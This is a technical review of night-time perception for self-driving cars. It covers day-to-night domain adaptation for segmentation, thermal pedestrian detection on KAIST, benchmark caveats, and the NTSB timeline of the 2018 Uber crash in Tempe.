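Before step 2, the software corrects the twilight pseudo-labels with the model's predictions for the matching day images. The GPS matches are only accurate to within metres, as Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *DarkDriving*. At a focal length of 2,000 pixels, moving the camera 1 metre sideways shifts a signpost 20 metres away by 100 pixels, while a post 10 centimetres wide covers only 10. GCMA smooths the day prediction over a wide area, following colour edges in the dark image, which can erase signs and poles. MGCDA instead estimates each pixel's distance and the camera's movement between the two images, then shifts each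 pixel to match. For 1,852 of the 2,920 twilight images, however, it found too few common points to do this and used GCMA's filter.

The last stage merges the two predictions:

merged = (Fₜ × Sₜ + α × F_day × S_day) / (Fₜ + α × F_day)

Sₜ and S_day are the class probabilities from the twilight and day images, and Fₜ and F_day are the highest probability in each. The weight α is normally 0.6. It drops to 0.3 if one image shows something that can move, such as a car or person, and the other gives that class a probability of 0.2 or less.

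If the model rates a twilight pixel as 0.4 building and 0.35 sky, and the day prediction is 0.9 sky and 0.05 building, the merged values are 0.67 for sky and 0.20 for building, so the pixel is correctly labeled sky. But if the model rates a pedestrian at dusk as 0.6 person and 0.3 road, and the day image shows empty road with a probability of 0.9, the merged values favor road by 0.49 to 0.41 even with α at 0.3, and the pedestrian is labeled road in the training data. At 0.7 for person and 0.2 for road, the pedestrian keeps the correct label. The correction therefore removes some of the people whom the model had identified correctly but with low confidence.

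The table shows what each part of MGCDA contributed on Dark Zurich's 151 test images.

| Training | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Daytime labels only | 28.5 |
| Adapted straight to night | 33.6 |
| Twilight images added in mixed order | 34.0 |
| Two steps, twilight then night | 38.2 |
| Two steps with GCMA's correction | 40.3 |
| Two steps with MGCDA's correction | 42.5 |
| Redrawn night images alone, one step | 40.2 |

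Twilight images helped only when they came in order, which supports the idea behind the method. But the last row takes away much of its appeal. Training once on Cityscapes images redrawn as night, with no twilight images or matched pairs, came within 2.3 points of the full procedure. (Brightening the night images for the daytime model, by contrast, lowered its score to between 18 and 23.)

The day images can also help while the car is driving. Correcting MGCDA's night predictions with stored daytime predictions for the same places raised the score from 42.5 to 44.1. This would require a daytime image of every road the car uses.

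### Relighting and alignment

DANNet (Wu, Wu et al., 2021) adapts a daytime segmenter to night in one stage, without using twilight images. It trains on labelled Cityscapes images and 2,416 pairs of night and day images from Dark Zurich.

A small relighting network adjusts every image, day or night, before the segmenter receives it. One term in its training loss pulls the average brightness of each 32-by-32-pixel block towards that of the current night image, so the network darkens day images. A second term smooths noise, and a third preserves the original image's structure.

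Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to tell label maps predicted for Cityscapes images from those predicted for Zurich images, one using daytime Zurich images and the other nighttime ones. The segmenter is trained to make them fail. A night prediction with sky in the middle of the road looks unlike anything in Cityscapes, so this training pushes predictions towards plausible street layouts, but it doesn't check whether the layout is correct for that street.

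The most specific guidance comes from the matched day image. The segmenter's prediction for the day image becomes the pseudo-label for its night partner, but only for things that stay put, such as road, walls, poles, signs, vegetation and sky. The total error is

L = 0.01 × lighting + segmentation + static + 0.01 × adversarial

where segmentation is the error on labelled Cityscapes images, static is the error against the day image's pseudo-labels, and adversarial measures how easily the discriminators tell the predictions apart. People get no pseudo-labels from the night images. The model can learn what they look like in the dark only indirectly, through the relighting and the discriminators.

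The class scores that Sakaridis and colleagues report for ACDC's 500 night test images show this effect. All of these results date from 2021 or earlier and are now out of date.

| Model | mIoU | Person | Rider | Bicycle | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet, daytime labels only | 29.0 | 40.8 | 24.8 | 19.1 | 0.1 |
| GCMA | 42.9 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 35.4 | 22.4 |
| MGCDA | 40.8 | 55.3 | 25.6 | 33.8 | 37.6 |
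| DANNet | 47.6 | 49.9 | 28.8 | 34.5 | 78.7 |
| RefineNet, 400 labelled night images | 52.2 | 60.3 | 35.5 | 45.3 | 78.1 |
| HRNet, 400 labelled night images | 63.2 | 71.7 | 48.8 | 55.9 | 83.9 |

DANNet leads GCMA by 4.7 points overall but trails it by 8 on people. Sky accounts for 3 of the 4.7 points, because a 56-point gain in one of 19 classes raises the mean by 56 / 19. GCMA would have been the better choice for a car that has to brake for pedestrians. GCMA also scores higher than MGCDA in the table but lower on Dark Zurich (42.0 against 42.5), so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

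### Self-training with a teacher and a student

From about 2021, most of the leading methods used self-training, in which a model learns from pseudo-labels made during the same training run. It involves two copies of the segmenter. The teacher labels the night images, and the student trains on those labels and on the human labels for day images. Kang, Mithun and colleagues (2025), in *Fieldable Low-Light Multi-Task Perception via Foundation-Model-Assisted Domain Adaptation*, write out the loss, which amounts to

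L = − Σ log p(human label) − Σ log p(pseudo-label)

The first sum is over the pixels of the day images and the second is over the pixels of the night images. In both, p is the probability the student assigns to the labeled class.

After each training step, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × student

This applies to every weight in the network. With α at 0.999, a typical value, the teacher takes about 1,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance to a student whose weights stay fixed. Moving this slowly averages out the student's fluctuations, so the teacher's labels are usually steadier than the student's own predictions.

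The teacher might give a pixel on a pedestrian's dark coat a probability of 0.7 for road, 0.2 for person and 0.1 for everything else, so the pseudo-label is road. If the student's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. To reduce the loss, training raises the student's raw score for road in proportion to 1 − 0.6 and lowers its score for person in proportion to 0.3. If one step changed the scores by those amounts, the probabilities would become 0.74 for road and 0.18 for person. With a human label of "person", the loss would have been 1.20, and training would have raised the score for person and lowered the score for road.

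The teacher then absorbs part of this change. When the same image returns, the teacher may give road a score of 0.75, and later 0.9. Many self-training methods give less weight to images where the teacher's confidence is low, which limits the damage at first. This safeguard fails once the teacher makes the error with high confidence, and the night images have no labels to correct it.

Self-training still works on the whole, because the same process also strengthens correct labels. If the teacher recognises most pedestrians under street lamps, the student learns what people look like at night, and this can carry over to pedestrians in dimmer light. The human labels for day images keep the classes from drifting too far. Most methods also cut objects out of labelled day images and paste them into night ones, so part of every mixed image has a correct label.

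*DAFormer* (2021) combined self-training with a transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image. *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies* (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, 2023) describes three measures that keep DAFormer from fitting the daytime data too closely. Training uses images with rare classes more often, penalises the network when its features for objects such as cars and people drift from those learned on ImageNet (a large general photograph collection), and raises the learning rate gradually at the start.

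HRDA, its 2022 successor, deals with image size. To save memory, most adaptation methods shrink the images, which loses distant pedestrians, or crop them, which loses the surroundings. HRDA processes a large region at low resolution and a small one at high resolution, and learns how to weight the two at each pixel. MIC, from the same group, hides random patches of a night image from the student, while the teacher labels the whole image. The student is trained to match the teacher's labels even in the hidden patches, so it learns to use the surroundings. This should help where a lit kerb or doorway shows what the dark area beside it is. It can't help much with a pedestrian in a hidden patch, since an empty pavement would fit the surroundings equally well.

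### Correction with a matched day image

Refign (2023) brings the matched day image back into self-training. One network aligns the day image to the dark one and estimates how reliable the match is at each pixel. The aligned day prediction then corrects the teacher's pseudo-labels, mainly where the match is good and the teacher's confidence is low. Refign needs the day images only during training.

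*Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares many of these methods on ACDC's full test set of 2,000 images. Only a quarter of the images show night, so the scores are higher than those in the previous table and can't be compared with them. The rows for RefineNet, GCMA, MGCDA and HRNet come from Sakaridis and colleagues, who used the same 2,000 images.

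| Model | Period | mIoU | Person | Road | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet, daytime labels only | History | 43.7 | 42.1 | 66.3 | 83.0 |
| GCMA | History | 53.4 | 57.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 |
| MGCDA | History | 48.9 | 54.1 | 76.0 | 88.6 |
| DAFormer | History | 55.3 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 45.8 |
| Refign with DAFormer | History | 65.5 | 62.1 | 89.5 | 95.7 |
| HRDA | History | 68.0 | 68.8 | 88.3 | 85.9 |
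| Refign with HRDA | History | 72.1 | 67.5 | 93.8 | 96.1 |
| HeuSCM with HRDA | 2026 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 93.6 | 96.4 |
| HRNet, 1,600 labelled ACDC images | History | 75.0 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 96.1 |

Neither comparison includes scores for DANNet or MIC on all four conditions. GCMA and MGCDA adapted to Dark Zurich, while the later methods had the advantage of adapting to unlabelled ACDC images.

DAFormer scores lower on road and sky than the unadapted RefineNet, an older network. This would happen if self-training reinforced an early mistake, but the scores alone can't prove that it did. Refign largely fixed both classes, raising the road score by 33 points and the sky score by 50. A picture of the same street taken hours earlier doesn't show who was there at night, and Refign helped much less with people. It raised the person score by 5 points with DAFormer and lowered it by 1.3 with HRDA.

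### Foundation models and a learned schedule

Kang and colleagues' FAMDA is one of two recent methods that try to improve the pseudo-labels in other ways. It uses foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad collections of images. One of them, Segment Anything, outlines objects without naming them. FAMDA gives every pixel within an outline the class that the teacher chose for most of those pixels. The other, Depth Anything, estimates distances, which the student learns to predict alongside the classes. FAMDA discards both foundation models after training.

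The vote cleans up ragged edges and scattered errors. If the teacher labels 70% of a pedestrian's pixels correctly, the vote labels the whole figure as person. But if dipped headlights show only the legs, and the teacher labels 40% of the figure as person and the rest as road, the vote labels the whole figure as road.

Kang and colleagues tested FAMDA on night images they recorded with a sensitive low-light camera on campus roads, pavements, car parks and dirt roads. They walked with the camera, pushed it on a cart and drove with it, sometimes with most street lamps off and sometimes into headlight glare. They adapted the model from Cityscapes using 1,000 unlabelled frames and tested it on 51 labelled ones. FAMDA scored 55.3 mIoU, compared with 52.9 for a DAFormer model of similar size and 43.9 for a version of Segment Anything that also names objects.

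The test shows that a daytime model can adapt to a new camera and a new place without matched day images, which makes adaptation much more convenient. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the lead over DAFormer is 2.4 points on 51 frames and the score covers 13 classes, leaving out riders, bicycles, motorcycles, trucks, buses and trains. Some of the June recordings also began at 8:30 in the evening and may show dusk rather than night. A mid-sized version processed 6.3 frames per second on the handheld prototype's small onboard computer. At that rate, a car travelling at 25 metres per second would cover about 4 metres between frames, though a car could carry a faster computer.

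HeuSCM, which Wang, Chen and colleagues published in March 2026, changes the order in which the model trains on classes. Earlier methods followed a fixed rule, such as easy classes first. HeuSCM uses a small network, called a scheduler, to rank the classes as training goes on. The ranking determines which objects to cut from labelled day images and paste into unlabelled images.

The scheduler learns from a reward calculated for each class. The reward is higher when the segmenter's internal features for that class are similar in day and dark images, and when they differ from those of other classes in the dark images. Classes that have earned little so far get more weight:

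weight of class c = (expected reward of class c)^(−α)

This α is a separate setting that controls how strongly the method favours the weak classes. Since the dark images have no labels, the reward uses the segmenter's own predictions to assign pixels to classes. If the segmenter mistakes dark coats for vegetation, their features count towards vegetation and are left out of the reward for people. The scheduler can shift training towards a neglected class, but it cannot detect the segmenter's confident errors.

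On Dark Zurich's 50 validation images, HeuSCM scored 52.8, the highest of the results that Wang, Chen and colleagues list. HRDA alone scored 42.1, and InforMS, an earlier method that also chooses which classes to practise, scored 52.5. HeuSCM and InforMS are effectively tied, since a 6-point change in a single class would produce the 0.3-point gap between them. MGCDA's 42.5 comes from the 151 test images and isn't comparable with these figures. The study doesn't give class scores for Dark Zurich, so the result for people at night is unknown.

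Across ACDC's four conditions, HeuSCM scored 70.9 for people. CoDA, a 2024 method that adapts from easier scenes to harder ones, scored 71.4 for people and 72.6 overall. HeuSCM's ablation tests on ACDC start from Refign and improve its score on the validation images by 1.6 points, so HeuSCM's strongest results still seem to depend on matched day images.

### What labelled night images achieve

On ACDC's night test images, training with night labels still improved segmentation much more than adaptation did. In the fairest comparison, which uses the same network throughout, RefineNet scored 29.0 with daytime labels, 42.9 with GCMA and 52.2 with 400 labelled night images, so adaptation recovered about 60% of the gain from labels. For people, it recovered nearly 90%, reaching 57.9 against 60.3 with labels. Adaptation can therefore come close to labels for some important classes, but a better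 network, HRNet, gained far more from the same labels, reaching 71.7 for people.

Training on a few labelled images can also work better than adaptation. Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods, published before mid-2021, on all four ACDC conditions, using the same DeepLabv2 network and 1,600 unlabelled images. Six scored below the unadapted model's 38.0, and the best reached 45.7. Training the same network on 100 labelled images gave 47.1. An average ACDC image took 3.3 hours to label, so 100 images take about 330 hours and the 400 night images about 1,320. A car maker can afford this, though it is expensive for a university group.

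Training on labelled images of bad conditions need not harm daytime performance. HRNet trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together scored 81.2 on Cityscapes, slightly above its original 80.4. Research on night driving shifted towards training on labels once large labelled night datasets such as NightCity appeared, according to *Diffusion-Guided Knowledge Distillation for Weakly-Supervised Low-Light Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Tang, 2025).

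Some of the improvement credited to adaptation may have little to do with darkness. DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0 on ACDC's night images when trained on Cityscapes, and 46.0 when trained instead on 400 labelled rain images from ACDC, with no night images. The rain images came from the same camera model and country as the night ones. The daytime model's poor night score must therefore be partly due to narrow training, and any method that exposes the model to ACDC or Zurich streets could raise the score without teaching it much about night.

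The test sets are too small and too similar to establish how well these methods work elsewhere. Dark Zurich's labelled images come from two laps in one city, and ACDC's come from several days of driving in Switzerland, mostly in towns with street lamps. Frames can be as little as 50 metres apart, so neighbouring frames may show the same buildings and parked cars. Few frames are likely to show a pedestrian on an unlit rural road, which is the hardest case for a car.

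Even with labels, night remains the hardest of ACDC's four conditions. HRNet trained on all 1,600 labelled images scored 65.3 at night, compared with 74.7 in fog, 76.3 in snow and 77.7 in rain. For people, the night score of 72.1 was closer to the 75.2 in rain and well above the 63.2 in fog. Because these scores are pixel-based, missing distant pedestrians barely lowers them.

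## Thermal cameras for finding people at night

Better sensors, image processing and training all depend on visible light reaching the camera. A thermal camera does not. It records the long-wave infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm, and the wavelength where that emission peaks depends on temperature:

peak wavelength in micrometres = 2,898 / temperature in kelvin

A surface at 300 kelvin (27 °C) emits most strongly at a wavelength near 9.7 micrometres. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2015) gives 9.3 micrometres for the human body, well inside the band of roughly 7.5 to 13 micrometres that thermal cameras record. Total emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface at 300 kelvin emits about 15% more than the same surface at 290. On a cool night, a person therefore stands out from the road in a thermal image without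 any lamp.

Engineers describe a thermal camera's sensitivity by its noise-equivalent temperature difference (NETD), the temperature difference that produces a signal as large as the noise. *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) used a camera with an NETD below 0.05 kelvin. If a coat is 2 degrees warmer than the road behind it, the signal is at least 40 times the noise in a single pixel. In visible light, the dark coat 50 metres from a headlamp gave two or three photons per pixel, for a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1. However, manufacturers measure NETD under favourable conditions, and a distant person who fills half a pixel produces only half the signal.

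Near-infrared cameras are often called "night vision" too, but unlike thermal cameras, they need a lamp. They record wavelengths of about 0.75 to 1.3 micrometres, where a body at 310 kelvin emits less than a billionth as much as it does at its peak wavelength. The lamp's light weakens with distance as a headlamp's does, but drivers can't see it, so it can stay on where a high beam would dazzle them. Hwang and colleagues consider thermal cameras better for finding pedestrians, partly because headlights and traffic signals interfere with them less. In 2005, BMW introduced a night-vision display with a thermal camera, and Mercedes-Benz introduced one with near-infrared lamps.

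### Colour and thermal images from one viewpoint

Most research on thermal pedestrian detection uses the KAIST dataset, which Hwang and colleagues recorded from the roof of a car by day and night. A coated silicon wafer let thermal radiation through to one camera and reflected visible light into another, so both had the same viewpoint. The dataset has 95,328 pairs of images showing 1,182 different people. The thermal sensor had only 320 by 256 pixels, and software enlarged its images to 640 by 512.

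Researchers score detectors on KAIST by their log-average miss rate. They set the confidence threshold to allow a given number of false alarms per image, measure the share of people missed, and repeat at nine settings. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (2021) gives the settings as evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false alarm per image. At KAIST's 20 frames per second, even the strictest setting allows an average of one false alarm every 5 seconds, so a car would need further checks before braking.

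The table gives miss rates in per cent, so lower is better. The 2015 rows use the dataset's original labels, and the other rows use corrected labels.

| Detector | Images used | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACF (2015) | Colour | 81.1 | 90.2 |
| ACF with thermal features (2015) | Both | 64.2 | 64.0 |
| YOLOv5 | Colour | 19.0 | 30.8 |
| YOLOv5 | Thermal | 24.8 | 15.7 |
| MS-DETR (2024) | Both | 7.8 | 3.2 |
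| HA-MLPD (2024) | Both | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Strip-Fusion (2026) | Both | 9.1 | 4.3 |

The YOLOv5 and MS-DETR figures come from Kanu-Asiegbu, Jotwani and Du (2026), who developed *Strip-Fusion*. At night, the thermal detector missed about half as many people as the colour one. By day, the colour detector did better, probably because sun-heated walls and roads clutter the thermal image. Using both cameras reduced misses far more than choosing the better one for the time of day.

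Strip-Fusion can also use several successive frames, but this hardly helped in the dark. With five frames, its miss rate was 4.1 at night and rose to 12.8 by day. It processed at most 2.7 frames per second, too few for a moving car. HA-MLPD, which has the lowest miss rates in the table, took about 20 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

These scores leave out most of the people a fast car would need to detect early. The standard test counts only people who are at least 55 pixels tall and at most partly hidden. With KAIST's lens, someone 1.7 metres tall appears shorter than 55 pixels beyond about 22 metres. Across day and night, YOLOv5 missed 74% of unobstructed people beyond 28 metres in colour images and 67% in thermal ones. MS-DETR, using both types of image, missed 32%.

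On the harder test, which counts everyone, however small or hidden, MS-DETR's overall miss rate was 20.6% and Strip-Fusion's best was 23.1%. *SLGNet* (2026) reports 19.9% overall and 20.6% at night, probably on this test, so its night figure is not evidence that it does worse than the detectors in the table.

### Labels that depend on the thermal image

KAIST's original test labels omitted many people. When a detector found one of them, the test counted the detection as a false alarm. In *Illumination-aware Faster R-CNN for Robust Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) found that corrected labels usually lowered miss rates by 10 to 15 points. With the old labels, the better detectors' miss rates stayed between 30 and 35 percent even as the detectors improved. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) therefore used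 the corrected test labels, as does most later work.

Training labels still vary. *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023) lists three rounds of relabelling and trains on two versions, one with 7,601 image pairs and the other with 8,892. Small differences in performance between detectors may therefore reflect the labels used to train them.

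Even with corrected labels, night-time scores are biased towards thermal cameras. Hwang and colleagues showed annotators both the colour and thermal images because distant pedestrians rarely appeared in the dark colour ones. Colour detectors were therefore penalised for missing people who were visible only in the thermal images. As in Dark Zurich, detectors weren't penalised for missing people the annotators couldn't see.

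The test set also has fewer separate cases than its 797 night images suggest. The images are video frames taken one second apart, and a person stays in view for 3.7 seconds on average, so the same person typically appears in three or four of them.

### Weighting the cameras by brightness

Combining colour and thermal images doesn't always improve detection. Li and colleagues built six versions of one detector that merged the two at different stages, from the raw input to the final scores. By day all six did better than either camera alone, but at night none did better than thermal alone, apparently because the dark colour images interfered with detection.

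Their remedy was to estimate how well lit the scene is and trust the cameras accordingly. A small network shrinks the colour image to 56 by 56 pixels and gives it a brightness value v between 0 and 1. It learns this from images labelled only "day" or "night". A formula then sets the weight w of the colour detector:

w = v / (1 + α × exp(−(v − 0.5) / β))

final confidence = w × colour confidence + (1 − w) × thermal confidence

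Training adjusts α and β, which start at 0.1 and 1. With those starting values, colour gets a weight of 0.09 in a dark scene with v = 0.1. If a pedestrian scores 0.1 in colour and 0.9 in thermal, the final confidence is 0.83, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. In a bright scene with v = 0.9, colour gets a weight of 0.84, so a sun-warmed post that scores 0.05 in colour and 0.6 in thermal has a final confidence of 0.14.

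On KAIST, the weighting lowered the overall miss rate by only 0.7 percentage points compared with a plain average, and by 5 points compared with switching abruptly between cameras. At night, the weighted detector still missed slightly more people than thermal alone. The weighting also relies on one brightness value for the whole image, which is crude for a street where one pedestrian may stand under a lamp and another in an unlit gateway.

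Later detectors learn to weight the cameras separately for each part of the image, which may be why they do much better at night than thermal alone. They also use better networks, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the weighting.

### Misaligned images and failed cameras

KAIST's colour and thermal images are not perfectly aligned, even though they share a viewpoint. In *Weakly Aligned Cross-Modal Learning for Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2019) drew separate boxes around 59,812 pedestrians in both sets of images. More than half of the pairs of boxes were misaligned, mostly by 10 pixels or less.

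To measure the harm from misalignment, researchers kept the thermal images fixed and shifted the colour ones. A shift of 6 pixels both sideways and vertically raised a detector's miss rate from 15.2% to 25.1% in the worst direction. A diagonal shift of 1 pixel lowered it slightly, to 14.7%, which suggests that the shift corrected some existing misalignment.

The AR-CNN detector estimates the misalignment between the colour and thermal images separately for each possible pedestrian. It extracts features from the same region of both images, predicts how far the colour region is displaced, and extracts the colour features again at the corrected position. During training, the software moves the colour regions at random so that the detector learns to handle shifts that are not in the training data.

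Thermal and visible images would be further out of alignment in a production car than in the KAIST dataset. Window glass blocks long-wave infrared, so the thermal camera can't sit behind the windscreen with the main camera. If it were in the grille, 0.8 metres lower, and both cameras had KAIST's focal length of about 720 pixels, an object 20 metres away would appear 29 pixels higher in the thermal image than in the visible one. At 40 metres the gap would be 14 pixels, so no single correction would fit both distances. Researchers are still working on this problem. *TriDifNet* (2026), for example, aligns the thermal and visible images before merging them and detecting people.

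Rathinam, Pauly and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Attention for Robust RGB-T Pedestrian Detection in Real-World Conditions*, tested the loss of a whole camera by replacing its images with black ones. These are the miss rates at night:

| Detector | Both cameras | Thermal only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBNet | 7.9 | 46.8 | 100 |
| AR-CNN | 8.4 | 8.6 | 97.9 |
| MLPD | 7.0 | 8.2 | 39.4 |
| HA-MLPD | 2.6 | 3.6 | 40.8 |
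| SSD, trained for one camera | – | 12.6 | 53.9 |

Without the thermal camera, MBNet and AR-CNN performed far worse than an ordinary colour detector because they had not been trained to work without thermal images. A car that depended on such a detector would be safer if it switched to a separate colour detector when the thermal camera failed.

Rathinam and colleagues' HA-MLPD detector avoids most of this damage. It uses a map of the areas each camera covers. Where both cameras have data, it uses each one's features to help select the useful parts of the other's, and where only one does, it relies on that camera. During training, the software blanks out each camera's whole image 10% of the time and blanks out random patches at the same rate.

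The blanking seems to matter more than the new network layer. In tests where the two views only partly overlapped, blanking accounted for 3.9 of the 5.3 points that a larger version of HA-MLPD gained over MLPD. The method also has to detect which areas are missing. This is easy when the missing pixels are black, but the method might not detect failures such as a muddy lens or a frozen picture.

### People hidden from a thermal camera

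Thermal cameras can also miss people. Glass hides the body heat of anyone behind it, such as someone in a bus shelter, and the outer surface of insulating clothing can be close to air temperature.

Kim and colleagues collected 1,000 daytime image pairs of people who were visible in colour but wholly or partly hidden in thermal. In 737 pairs people stood behind windows, and in 263 some wore firefighting gear or other insulating clothes. On these pairs, four existing detectors that were trained on KAIST and used both cameras had average precisions of only 4 to 37 out of 100. Nearly every labelled person in KAIST appears warm in thermal, so the detectors had apparently learned to treat areas without warmth as empty of people.

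The CMM detector scores each region from colour alone, from thermal alone and from both. If the two cameras agree, it keeps the combined score. If they disagree, it subtracts the part that comes directly from the thermal image, so it can still detect a person who is cold but clearly visible. It scored 70 on the new images without training on similar ones. On KAIST at night, its miss rate was 5.9, compared with 5.1 for the detector it was built on, so the correction made it slightly less accurate in the dark.

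All this assumes a usable colour image. The new images were taken by day and show eight volunteers no more than 15 metres away. A pedestrian in well-insulated clothing on an unlit road could be hard to find with either a thermal or a colour camera.

### Segmentation without night labels

A street's appearance changes less between day and night in thermal images than in colour ones, so a segmenter can use thermal images to avoid much of the difficulty of adapting to night. For *HeatNet*, Vertens, Zürn and Burgard (2020) recorded about 20,600 pairs of colour and thermal images around Freiburg in Germany, 8,596 of them at night. None of the training images were labelled by hand.

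They trained HeatNet in four steps:

1. A colour segmenter, trained on a public set of labelled street photographs, labelled the daytime colour images.
2. Because the cameras were aligned, the same labels fitted the daytime thermal images. A thermal segmenter trained on them and then labelled the night images.
3. A segmenter that takes both images trained on the daytime labels and the thermal segmenter's night labels.
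4. It then trained further without the night labels, using a discriminator, as DANNet does, to make its night predictions resemble its day ones.

The table gives scores on 32 labelled night images.

| Model | mIoU at night |
|---|---|
| Colour, daytime labels | 25.1 |
| Colour, with discriminator | 43.2 |
| Thermal, daytime labels | 57.0 |
| Both, daytime labels | 33.7 |
| Both, with discriminator | 56.3 |
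| HeatNet, all four steps | 59.0 |

The thermal segmenter scored 57.0 at night without any adaptation. Adding colour images lowered this to 33.7, the same kind of interference that Li and colleagues saw in detectors. HeatNet's full training scored only 2 points higher than thermal alone, though the gain was larger for people, from 49.6 to 54.9. With only 32 test images, neither gain is very certain. In *MULTIAQUA*, Muhovič and Perš (2025) later pursued the same aim for boats, training segmenters on daytime images from several kinds of camera for use in near darkness.

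HeatNet can also help cars that have no thermal camera. Vertens and colleagues used its night predictions to train a segmenter that needs only colour images. On 30 night images from BDD100K, this segmenter scored 36.8, compared with 24.6 for the original colour segmenter. Most of that gain came from roads, buildings and cars. The score for people rose only from 24.5 to 27.4, and many of BDD100K's night labels are unreliable. Using thermal images only in training can't help the segmenter find a pedestrian the colour camera didn't record.

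### Range, contrast and cost

A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 64 metres to stop. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall covers about 10 rows of pixels on KAIST's thermal sensor and 53 on the driving camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. A 640-by-512 thermal sensor with the same field of view would give about 19 rows. A lens with a narrower field of view would give more rows but show less of the roadside, where pedestrians step out.

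The thermal contrast between a person and the road depends on the weather. On a night at 10 °C, the surface of a person's clothes may be several degrees warmer than the road. After a hot day, the road may still be at 40 °C and look brighter than the person. As the road cools, its temperature passes through that of the person's skin and clothes. Where the difference is only 0.1 degrees, an NETD of 0.05 degrees gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. Averaging over many pixels helps, but a detector trained on bright figures against cool streets may not recognise a faint or dark figure.

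A thermal camera can't replace a colour camera, so it is an added expense. It can't distinguish a red signal from a green one by colour, and painted lines are nearly invisible to it when they are at the same temperature as the road and emit infrared about equally well. Its lens needs germanium or a special infrared glass, and rough estimates put the camera's price to car makers in the hundreds of dollars, compared with tens for an ordinary camera.

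### Thermal cameras on the road

Despite the expense, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses thermal cameras alongside ordinary cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo's published sensor list for its sixth-generation robotaxi has no thermal camera, and Tesla relies on ordinary cameras. BMW and Audi have offered thermal night vision as an option on consumer cars, mainly to warn the driver.

Miss rates on recorded images don't measure whether a car would brake in time. Around 2020, the thermal camera maker FLIR worked with the consultancy VSI Labs on track tests of a prototype that used a thermal camera for pedestrian braking. These were a manufacturer's tests, and the system was not on sale.

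The designers of an independent test would have to decide how warm to make the dummy. An unheated dummy would be at air temperature and nearly invisible to a thermal camera, while one heated all over to 35 °C would stand out more than a person in a winter coat. The US rule on pedestrian braking specifies the result a car must achieve but lets the manufacturer choose the sensors.

Makers of thermal cameras argue that theirs is the only sensor that detects people by their warmth, even beyond the reach of the headlamps. The night results give this limited support. Without thermal images, HA-MLPD's miss rate rose from 2.6% to 40.8%, but the colour images came from a 640-by-480 camera of about 2015, and the detectors had no radar or lidar.

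Companies that leave out thermal cameras are in effect assuming that other equipment can make up for their absence. A current car camera has far more pixels, adjustable headlamps can light a whole pedestrian, and lidar and radar work in darkness. The KAIST dataset can't be used to check that assumption, because it doesn't include those sensors or headlamps. A thermal camera probably adds most to a car with only a camera and a radar, on unlit roads where oncoming traffic keeps the headlamps dipped. It adds less to a robotaxi whose lidar already measures the shape of anyone nearby.

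## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car's records show that its sensors had detected her more than 5 seconds before the impact. In a dashcam video, however, she seemed to appear out of the dark, and many viewers concluded that the crash was unavoidable.

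The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and experimental software designed to do all the driving on mapped routes. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which doesn't assign blame, investigated the crash for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a second-by-second record of what the software did.

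### The last six seconds

In the table, "other" is the software's label for an unknown object. The SUV was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No response |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | No response |
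| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
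| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Software recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| About 1 | – | – | – | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software had slowed the car earlier for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

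The Uber car's driving system sensed the pedestrian but failed to classify her as a person, predict where she would go, or act in time. Accounts of the crash often merge these failures into the incorrect claim that the car "didn't see her".

### Detection without recognition

The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. Darkness does not weaken either signal. The system reported no sensor faults and tracked her until the impact.

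The software never classified her as a pedestrian, although it could recognise pedestrians. Her outline was probably part of the difficulty, because the bicycle was on her left, the side away from the SUV, and the lidar would have recorded a person overlapping two wheels and a frame.

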